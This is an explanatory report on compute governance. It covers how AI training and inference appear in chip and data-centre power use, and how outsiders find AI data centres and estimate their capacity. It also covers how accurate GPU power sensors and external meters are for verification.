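# Measuring and controlling the hardware that trains and runs AI models

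## How AI computation appears in hardware

Large AI models run on specialised chips, in buildings that hold thousands of them. Training is the computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large training job can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running a model, without changing its parameters, to produce answers, code or images. One copy of a model needs far fewer chips for inference than for training, but a popular service runs many copies around the clock. Both training and inference use electricity, give off heat and take time, whether or not the company running them discloses the work. Governments and researchers have therefore begun to ask how far they could use the hardware to check, limit or stop what AI developers do. This field is usually called compute governance, because the industry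 calls computing power "compute".

### From the chip to the building

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). The American company NVIDIA designs most of the AI chips in data centres, which are called graphics processing units (GPUs). Their work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. A chip's headline figure is its peak rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). NVIDIA lists its H100 GPU at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in a common 16-bit number format. That figure assumes a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero; without it, the peak rate is half as high, about 989 trillion. A FLOP/s figure means little without the number format, because the same chip can have very different peak rates in different formats. NVIDIA lists its newer Rubin GPU at 4,000 trillion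 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 35,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers.

The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which can supply data to its arithmetic units at 3.35 terabytes per second, and links that exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips. A clock sets the pace of the arithmetic. Raising the clock speed allows more operations per second but uses disproportionately more power, because the voltage usually has to rise as well. The H100 draws at most 700 watts, and its owner can set a lower limit.

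Few jobs come near a chip's peak rate. Utilisation is the share of that rate that a job achieves. For example, an H100 doing 400 trillion FLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic has a utilisation of about 40%. NVIDIA's driver also reports a "GPU utilisation", but this is the share of time in which any program was running on the chip. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the share of a data centre's servers that have a job. Either of these measures can be 100% while most of the chips' arithmetic units do nothing.

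Vercellino and colleagues measured power draw at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, where each GPU server holds four H100s and two ordinary processors. An idle H100 drew 72.5 watts, and peak draw under a stress test averaged 696 watts across the chips. A rack, a standard-size cabinet, typically holds eight to twelve such servers. Racks fill a hall, and the building around the halls supplies power and cooling.

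Commercial sites are far larger. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Each of its five buildings has four halls, and each hall has three main switchboards of about 3 megawatts that receive power from the grid. The power then passes through smaller switchboards and reaches the racks through panels with a limit of 197.5 kilowatts. A rack holds 36 GPUs, which typically use more than 70% of its power; processors, switches, fans and conversion losses account for the rest. One network connecting the racks carries traffic among the GPUs at 800 gigabits per second per GPU, and a second carries general traffic at 200.

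The site's supply works out to about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, although Meta's engineers limited the GPU itself to 1.02 kilowatts. Any estimate of the number of chips from a site's electricity supply has to allow for that gap. Nearly all the power ends up as heat, and removing the heat takes additional power. Meta sets aside about 300 kilowatts of every 3-megawatt switchboard for cooling and similar machinery, which can need more on hot days.

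### One training step

Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they use the errors in those predictions to calculate how each parameter should change. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), the backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. Both passes consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the chips' arithmetic units busy and their power draw high.

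Each training step ends with the parameter update, which reads and rewrites the parameters but does very little arithmetic on each. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the update runs, and the chip draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current into a single H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) and found that this update, which inference lacks, does the most to make training recognisable from outside.

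A large training job splits each batch among many chips, which must combine their results over the links between them before the model is updated. Many of the arithmetic units are idle during this exchange, so the whole cluster works and pauses together, and its power draw rises and falls in cycles. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) puts the high-power part at 55% to 80% of each cycle, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) considers cycles of one to ten seconds. The second paper calculates the swing for H100s that go from about 100 watts at idle to 700 at full load. Including losses in the power supplies, the swing at the grid is 667 watts per chip, or 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 chips in step.

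Accounts differ on how the exchange affects the power a cluster draws from the grid. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes a brief spike in power as the network saturates. *EasyRider* (2026) describes large clusters whose power draw falls by 80% to 95% within a fraction of a second. The drop seems better supported, because Ardestani and colleagues, who run such a cluster, saw dips sharp enough that they wrote software to smooth them, which reduced performance by less than 3%.

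### One inference request

Chips process a chatbot request in two phases. They first process all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and store intermediate results in memory. They then generate the answer one token at a time, fetching the model's parameters and the stored results from memory for each new token.

Reading a prompt is heavy on arithmetic, and generating tokens is heavy on memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this precise with a standard formula:

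$$\text{achievable FLOP/s} = \min(P,\; B \cdot I)$$

Here $P$ is the chip's peak rate, $B$ is the number of bytes per second that memory can deliver, and $I$ is the number of operations the job performs on each byte it fetches. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) apply this to the H200, which has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and memory that delivers 4.8 trillion bytes per second. A job therefore needs about 206 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units fully busy. Reading a long prompt exceeds this threshold because each parameter, once fetched, is used for every token in the prompt. Generation for a single user performs only one operation per byte, since a 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and takes part in one multiplication and one addition. This limits the chip to 4.8 trillion FLOP/s, about half a percent of its peak. Operators recover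 much of the loss by generating for many users at once, so that one fetch of the parameters serves them all, though each user's stored results must still be fetched separately.

Power draw follows the same pattern, with exceptions. Ma and colleagues ran models of about 4 billion parameters on one H200, a chip rated at 700 watts, and recorded 147 to 292 watts during generation. Their software left the chip idle between operations, which lowered these figures. When they combined large batches with long answers, the chip drew close to 700 watts with some models.

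Over a whole request, generation usually uses most of the energy because it lasts longer. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prompt reading as a short burst of high power and generation as a longer period of lower power. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), total energy rose almost exactly in line with the number of tokens generated, and prompt reading added a negligible amount. Prompt reading probably takes a larger share of the energy when prompts are very long, since the same study found that beyond a certain prompt length it takes more time than generation.

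Inference also loads the links between chips differently than training does. A model too big for one chip is split across several, which exchange intermediate results for every token. But this exchange stays within that group, and the whole site doesn't have to pause at once. The load rises and falls with the number of people using the service.

Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of building models that reason, combines inference and training. The model generates many attempts at a task, a checking program or another model scores them, and the scores are used to update the model's parameters. *Jet-RL* (2026) divides each step into prompt reading, token generation and training proper. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured two workloads in which generating the attempts took 49% and 58%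 of the time, and cites earlier studies in which it took from about 70% to over 90%. Some systems run generation and parameter updates in parallel on separate hardware (*ReFlow*, 2026). Some chips may then do only inference for the whole training run, but unlike chips serving an ordinary chatbot, they keep receiving new parameters from the machines that do the updates.

### Reading a quantity and changing it

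Measuring means reading a quantity, such as the power a chip draws, and actuating means changing one, for instance by slowing the chip's clock. NVIDIA's management software does both. It reports power draw and accepts a power cap, which the chip stays within by lowering its clock speed. The cap may have little effect on the actual draw. When Ma and colleagues tried caps from 280 to 700 watts on an H200 that was generating text for one user, the draw stayed between 150 and 215 watts under all of them. Knowing only the cap would have given an upper bound on the power draw but no information about the work the chip was doing.

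Different parties hold these abilities:

| Party | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (runs the hardware and its software) | Everything the chips and the building's meters report | Jobs, clock speeds, power caps, network connections, power supply |
| Cloud provider (an operator that rents chips to others) | Each customer's chip-hours, power and network use | Each customer's access, on top of an operator's other controls |
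| Chipmaker | Test results before sale; afterwards, what owners or their chips send back | The chip's design, its maximum settings and its built-in software |
| Grid company | Power at the site's connection | The supply to the whole site |
| Outside verifier | The operator's reports, and its own instruments where it has access | Nothing, unless a law, a contract or a feature of the chip provides for it |

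Operators routinely use power measurements to adjust hardware settings. Meta's control system reads the power at each switchboard or panel every second, averages the readings over seven seconds, and lowers the power caps on the GPUs downstream when the load nears 97% of the limit. A building's owner may not have such detailed data. Vercellino and colleagues note that colocation firms, which lease space and computing resources to several customers, often know little about how much power individual racks or servers draw. Cloud providers have more information. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network traffic among the records they already collect for commercial purposes.

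A grid company can record a training job's power pattern at a coarser scale, in the load at a substation, but the operator's scheduling software determines that pattern. A verifier with access to the building can use its own equipment, as Gargiulo and Kulp did when they clamped a probe around the power cables of their H200.

### Control through software

Operators control their hardware day to day mostly through software. A scheduler assigns jobs to chips and sets when they run. Accounts determine who may submit jobs. The driver, the program a server uses to send commands to its chips, sets clock speeds and power caps. Usage policies prohibit certain activities, and the provider can close the accounts of customers who break them. Software control takes little effort and is precise enough that a provider can stop one customer's job and leave the others running.

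The driver passes its requests to firmware, the low-level software stored on the chip, and the firmware and the circuits determine what happens. In one harmless example, Ma and colleagues found that the clock ran at 1,590 megahertz instead of the usual 1,830 in two of the 15 combinations of model and power cap they tested. They traced the difference to the firmware, not to the cap.

Monitoring is harder when the operator does not want to comply. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish the cloud tenant, who controls only its own programs, from the operator, who controls the whole software stack. A provider's software can restrain a tenant reasonably well, but an operator can replace the scheduler and modify the driver. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could also report fabricated power readings. Rahman and Tajdari's monitoring method therefore requires hardware that stops the operator from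 disabling or altering the readings, which they say software alone cannot do. One part of the usual solution is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of its identity and firmware.

### Why compute attracts regulators

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are the easiest of these to govern, because outsiders can detect them, suppliers can withhold them, regulators can count them, and few companies make them. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the same reasons and notes that one firm, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

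The strongest argument for controlling AI through hardware is that access to chips can be withheld. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm or trained model. A chip has finite capacity, so one user's work displaces another's, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply. But Sastry and colleagues accept that running a single copy of a trained model may take only a few dozen chips. Control over compute therefore mainly constrains training and very large services, and has much less effect on someone who already has the model.

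It is easy to count chips but hard to measure how much computation they have done. Chips have published specifications, but their utilisation can fall below 1%, as it does when a model generates output for a single user, and the Rubin GPU's peak speed varies almost ninefold between 16-bit and 4-bit numbers. Sastry and colleagues wrote that computing power can be easily measured, reported and verified, which fits an inventory of hardware better than a record of computation. Two years later, Ansari reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the UK, and found that all of them relied on developers' own figures and none had an independent technical means of checking them.

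Detecting AI data centres depends on their size. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a large cluster with 20,000 H100s, which drew more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. The Meta site has six times that power supply and is part of a planned one-gigawatt cluster. Facilities on this scale need grid connections, cooling plant and permits, which are difficult to hide. Sastry and colleagues concede that some could still be placed underground or inside other industrial buildings. Finding a data centre also does not establish which models it runs, or whether it runs AI at all.

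## Finding AI data centres and estimating their capacity

An outsider can often learn of a large AI data centre before it opens, because the builder needs land, permits and electricity. In the United States, air-quality permits are especially informative. Data centres keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and because the generators pollute, the builder has to tell the local regulator how many it will install and how much power each can supply. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup capacity. Permit applications for gas turbines can also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. *Methodology*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains how the group uses such documents.

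Companies sometimes use non-disclosure agreements to keep details of a planned data centre from the public in its early stages. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes a man who approached a landowner and would say only that he represented a "Fortune 100 company". He offered limited information about the project in return for a signed agreement, and the owner refused. Such agreements can hide who is building a data centre and why, but they do little to hide the physical site.

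Outside the United States, analysts may have only coarse statistics. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) cites local statistics bureau figures showing that internet data services in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier. That is an average of about 920 megawatts. But the city had attracted 84 data centre projects by the end of 2025, and the total does not show how much power each one uses or how much of it goes to AI.

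### Satellite and thermal images

To find AI data centres in satellite images, Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all of these. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Recognising the equipment requires images in which each pixel covers half a metre or less, and commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states declare about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites as a precedent.

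The equipment is not always visible. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and substations in China often are too. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, but Epoch AI believes it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

Repeated satellite images show when construction began and how far it has progressed, so they are useful for checking company announcements. In January 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (Tom's Hardware) reported that satellite images of the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling.

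A finished building may not be running yet. At a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* infers operation from water vapour above the towers and from coloured streaks on the cooling fans, which appear when the blades move while the satellite takes the picture. Thermal cameras detect heat directly. In SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a drone survey of a 50-megawatt unit found cooling equipment installed across the roof but uniformly cold, and SynMax concluded that the unit was not operating. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* presents similar checks from orbit. SynMax and SatVu both sell these services, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since the chips and their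 cooling run constantly.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI ranks data centres by IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing equipment without its cooling. When it doesn't know which chips a site contains, it works from the cooling plant. It fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so that the number and width of the fans give an estimate of how much heat each unit can remove. Then:

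$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{number of units} \times \text{capacity of each}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. To get the power capacity of the whole site, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE). Epoch assumes a ratio of 1.2 for very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

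One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matches the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI had other reference values, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of those values. These comparisons probably make the model look slightly more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI used the same reference data to tune it. More generally, Epoch AI claims only that an IT power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for the building's size.

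In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data centre, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power. An Amazon site in New Carlisle, used by Anthropic, was second with 1,037 megawatts. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle first and still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, an estimate from the summer. Given the factor of 1.4, the order of the top two remains uncertain.

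Separate lines of evidence can agree well, as they did for the 946-megawatt estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a filing for SpaceX's share offering implied about 830 megawatts for the AI servers, or 946 with the rest of the computing equipment. The visible cooling equipment suggested about 850 megawatts, and the gas turbines about 900.

The late-November list covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that its database includes 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database often misses sites below 100 megawatts. Its power figures are for capacity, and average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of that.

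### From megawatts to chips

The SpaceX filing also allows an estimate of power per chip. It lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 megawatts of computing power for the first cluster at Colossus 2. Epoch AI interprets the 210 megawatts as covering the GPUs and the servers that hold them, and adds 14% for the other computing equipment. The total is 239 megawatts, or 2.17 kilowatts per GPU.

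Suppose an outsider knows only that a large cloud company's site can draw 300 megawatts, and guesses that it is full of these GPUs. Each has a peak rate of about 5,000 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. The calculation runs:

$$\frac{300\ \text{MW}}{1.2} = 250\ \text{MW of IT power}$$

$$\frac{250\ \text{MW}}{2.17\ \text{kW}} \approx 115{,}000\ \text{GPUs}$$

$$115{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{15} \approx 5.75 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

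Epoch AI would express this as about 290,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, which is an H100's peak speed for 8-bit calculations without the shortcut that skips multiplications by zero.

Cooling overhead alone noticeably changes the estimate. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the same 300 megawatts would support about 99,000 GPUs. The 150-megawatt Meta site, where engineers limited the power of each GPU, has only about 1.8 kilowatts of supply per GPU, including cooling. At that ratio, 300 megawatts would support about 166,000 GPUs.

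The type of chip matters even more. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for several sites, including a projection from its *Google Omaha*. The last column shows computing capacity divided by IT power.

| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
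| Google Omaha | Google TPU | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| Colossus 2 | NVIDIA B200 and B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha, projected for 2028 | Google TPU | 395 | 904,000 | 2,290 |

A megawatt at Colossus 2 therefore supports about two and a half times as much peak arithmetic as a megawatt at Horinger. When nobody has disclosed a site's chips, Epoch AI infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. According to a November 2026 entry in *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI revised its view of which chips were in Huawei's Wuhu site and cut its estimate from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, while its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts.

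### Chip sales and customs records

Another approach is to count AI chips using sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Knowing the owner narrows the search, but a company with many buildings could have put the chips in any of them.

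*Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes using customs data to track the main components of large computing sites across borders. Smuggling limits how much these records can reveal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's AI computing capacity. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Trade and company records can still expose some smuggling routes. C4ADS (2026) used them to trace restricted NVIDIA chips through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen, and to map the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that US authorities were already scrutinising.

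### What size of site can stay hidden

Satellite searches seem to work well down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Cooling equipment makes the larger sites easier to recognise. A 10-megawatt site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers, which few buildings of that size have. At 1 megawatt, the chillers look like those of a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kilowatts, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Small clusters may also occupy part of an existing office building or city data centre and need no new construction.

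The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain because it rests on one analysis with only a few small sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit is also measured in power, so the amount of computation possible below it grows with each generation of chips. Ten megawatts of IT power can run about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of computation to power, and could run about 23,000 at the ratio projected for Omaha in 2028.

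Sites that generate their own electricity may not appear in utility records. Cleanview, which tracks power projects, found that Colossus 2 had no utility power in 2026. A grid company could therefore have missed the largest known AI data centre, although the site's gas turbines were clearly visible in satellite images.

Building a data centre underground would remove most of the visual evidence. Sensors for vibration, sound and electromagnetic emissions can help to confirm a suspicion, but they have to be close to the site, so they are little use for searching a whole country. Excavation is easier to notice, and intelligence agencies already have ways to detect it, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers an undersea site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It concludes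 that such a site is technically feasible but very demanding, mainly because large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs. Heat would reveal the site only in very shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones and satellite images of the construction work look more promising for detection.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that a hidden cluster could contain at most on the order of a million chips. They assume that investigators could trace a large share of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, and that the rest might all be in one place. *Introducing Plan A*, an account of a proposed US–Chinese agreement on AI, reports a lower figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which expects that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million. This estimate assumes that both governments cooperate and that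 investigators can use the customer records of NVIDIA, TSMC and other suppliers. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the project's team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

Neither figure is a good guess at the size of a single secret site. Even at 1 kilowatt each, 300,000 chips would need 300 megawatts, thirty times the level at which Clymer's program began to miss sites. Splitting the chips across several sites would make each one easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten's own judgement is probably more useful. They think nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A site of 100,000 would have about 7% of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2.

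### Why power use does not prove AI work

Unlike most offices and shops, data centres draw a large and fairly steady load day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. Investigators can therefore use a utility's records to list candidate sites, but they have to check those sites in other ways.

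Satellite images can rule out many of the factories on that list, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. The amount of cooling helps somewhat, because AI chips use so much power per rack. At Horinger, Epoch AI excluded one of three zones from its estimate because it had too little cooling for AI. Even racks that use this much power may be running other work. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modelling or financial calculations on similar machines, and that no published study has measured how often a test based on power readings would raise a false alarm.

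Monitoring network traffic from outside doesn't help much either, because the heavy traffic between chips during training stays on the site's internal network. Several companies may also share one site. Anthropic, the coding-tool company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself all use Colossus 2, so a meter on its main power supply would show only their combined use.

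## Choosing meters and protecting their readings

Inside a data centre, a verifier can measure individual racks, servers and chips, which avoids the problem of several companies sharing one main supply. A well-calibrated meter that takes one reading a second is enough to measure the energy a server uses in a month, but picking out the parameter update within a training step requires a much faster meter. A verifier who doesn't trust the operator also has to consider who could have altered a reading before the verifier received it.

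### Readings from the chip itself

NVIDIA supplies two pieces of software for reading the sensors and counters on its GPUs. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) comes with the driver, and many people use it through the command-line tool nvidia-smi. Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) is meant for whole clusters and adds finer measurements, such as the traffic between GPUs and the activity of the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices.

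Rahman and Tajdari's classifier for recognising training used only nine NVML signals, read once a second: the shares of time the GPU and its memory were busy, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the arithmetic units and the memory, and the traffic into and out of the GPU over its connection to the server. Reading the signals did not measurably slow the work, and every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides them. The signals contain no model parameters or training data, so companies have less reason to object to sharing them.

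A kernel profiler gives far more detail. It measures what the chip does during each kernel, a small program such as a single matrix multiplication. Programmers use profilers for debugging and tuning, but they slow programs severely. Rahman and Tajdari cite an added running time of 1,200% to 5,300% for NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Compute, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours. This slowdown rules out continuous monitoring, though a verifier might still profile a short sample of a job.

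NVML's current power reading updates only about ten times a second on many GPUs, so software that polls more often gets repeated values. Some chips also store a finer history. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) retrieved power readings 20 milliseconds apart from an H100, and other measurements 200 milliseconds apart. DCGM can collect data every 100 milliseconds. Long averages can use much slower sampling. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combined tensor-core activity and clock speed into an efficiency figure of about 55%. With one sample every 30 seconds for 50 minutes, the sampling error stayed below 0.22 percentage points.

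NVML keeps a running total of energy use in millijoules, which measures energy better than repeated power readings do. Subtracting the total at the start of a job from the total at the end gives the energy used during the job. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter because NVML's one-second power averages smooth out short bursts of text generation.

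Not every chip has the energy counter. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) found it on data-centre GPUs but not on workstation and consumer cards. It also found that nvidia-smi wrongly reported some server cards as lacking the counter. The study's software labels every energy figure with the method that produced it and never accepts a zero as a measurement, because a failed counter would make a job look more efficient than it was. A verifier needs the same precaution, since a failed counter could make a busy chip look idle.

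Counters with the same name can also measure different things. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, trained models on five NVIDIA GPUs and one AMD GPU, the MI210. The MI210's "GPU utilisation" counter stayed at 100% whether a job achieved 1% or 44% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate.

### The accuracy of the built-in power sensor

Most NVIDIA GPUs measure their power with a shunt resistor, a very small known resistance in the supply line. The voltage across it gives the current. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs and connected an external meter to those they could physically reach. NVIDIA's documentation specified accuracy within 5 watts, but the study found an error proportional to the power, usually within 5%, which would be up to 35 watts on a 700-watt H100.

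Each card's error was very consistent, so comparing two jobs on the same card is still reliable. The error varied randomly from card to card, so much of it should cancel out across thousands of GPUs, although Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed.

The timing of the readings caused bigger errors. An A100, the predecessor of the H100, averaged its power over only 25 milliseconds in every 100. Repeated runs of one short program gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. When the load rose and fell every 100 milliseconds, almost in step with the sensor, the standard deviation of the energy error reached 30%. Adding short delays between repetitions, so that the sensor sampled different parts of the work, reduced the standard deviation to below 5%.

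The H100 has the same gaps in its "instant" power reading, but its default reading averages over one second. On some other GPUs, driver updates in 2023 changed the default from a one-second average to a tenth-of-a-second average and back. An old power log may therefore be hard to interpret without the driver version.

Later tests suggest that much of the trouble comes from how people collect the readings. For *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025), Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues connected a calibrated meter to a server with four H100s and trained 500 small image models on one of the GPUs. Over a whole training run, the energy figures from nvidia-smi had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter's. Over single passes through the training data, the correlation was only 0.64. In 39% of the passes, nvidia-smi returned ten readings or fewer. Those passes lasted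 about 12 seconds on average, so it should have returned more than a hundred. In a follow-up with 20 models, reading NVML directly gave a correlation of 0.99 for single passes as well.

Correlation shows only that two meters rise and fall together, so a sensor that always read 5% low could still have a correlation of 1 with an accurate meter. Enskat and Wiesner compared the readings of two other NVIDIA cards with those of external meters and found an almost exactly linear relationship, which also doesn't rule out a consistent error. Together, the tests suggest that a GPU's own measurement of its energy use over several hours is usually accurate to about 5%, if the software collects the readings properly and nobody has interfered with them.

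### Meters outside the chip

Kocher and colleagues' external meter took ten readings a second. Its stated accuracy, 0.07% plus 0.04% of the measuring range, means an error of less than 10 watts for a server drawing 3 kilowatts. But it measures the power drawn by the whole server. After subtracting the GPUs' and ordinary processors' own power readings, Kocher and colleagues had 783 watts left over when the server was idle and 941 watts during a stress test of the processors and memory. Fans and power-supply losses presumably account for much of this.

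A verifier could use such a meter to check the operator's GPU readings, but would have to allow for that variation of about 160 watts and for the error of the GPUs' own sensors. The comparison would easily reveal that a server's four GPUs, reported as idle, were each drawing 700 watts, but it could not reliably detect a discrepancy of 100 watts.

Rack and panel meters cover more equipment with fewer instruments, and many data centres, including Meta's, already have them. Even very cheap meters can provide a rough check. For example, Rahman and Tajdari used a household smart plug to check the reported power of 49 workloads on a desktop computer.

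A verifier can measure a single GPU independently by putting a meter between the card and its power supply. *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source meter that takes 20,000 readings a second and costs less than €100 in parts. Each of its main 12-volt sensors has a worst-case error of about 4 or 5 watts, and average readings changed by less than 0.1 watts over 50 hours. The paper also lists commercial alternatives, including one that costs $60 and another that costs €975. The $60 meter provides only ten readings a second with its own software, but Yang and colleagues wrote replacement software that recorded 5,000 a second.

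On an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada, the external meter PowerSensor3 recorded brief dips in power while a program ran, but NVML, which reports the chip's built-in readings, missed them. On an AMD W7700, the built-in readings closely matched PowerSensor3's. A chip's own sensor can evidently be quite good, and the weakness van der Vlugt and colleagues found is particular to NVIDIA's.

Installing PowerSensor3 means opening the server and interrupting the power lines. A clamp-on probe avoids that. Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around a cable and produces a voltage when the current in the cable changes. Their coil covers frequencies from 34 hertz to 30 megahertz. It has no DC response, meaning that a steady current produces no signal, so it cannot measure total energy. It also misses the slow rise and fall of a training cycle that lasts several seconds, which is below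 its frequency range. It does record rapid variation in the current, and the pattern of that variation changes as the chip moves from one kind of work to another.

Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. For comparison, reading nine NVML signals once a second from all 83,000 GPUs at the Meta site would produce about 750,000 values a second. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't need most of their probe's speed. The patterns from AI work lay mainly below 20 kilohertz, and their classifier did almost as well with 256 times fewer readings, about 39,000 a second. PowerSensor3 would also measure total energy, and its 20,000 readings a second can capture frequencies up to 10 kilohertz, half of that 20-kilohertz range. It would be worth testing whether that is enough to recognise training.

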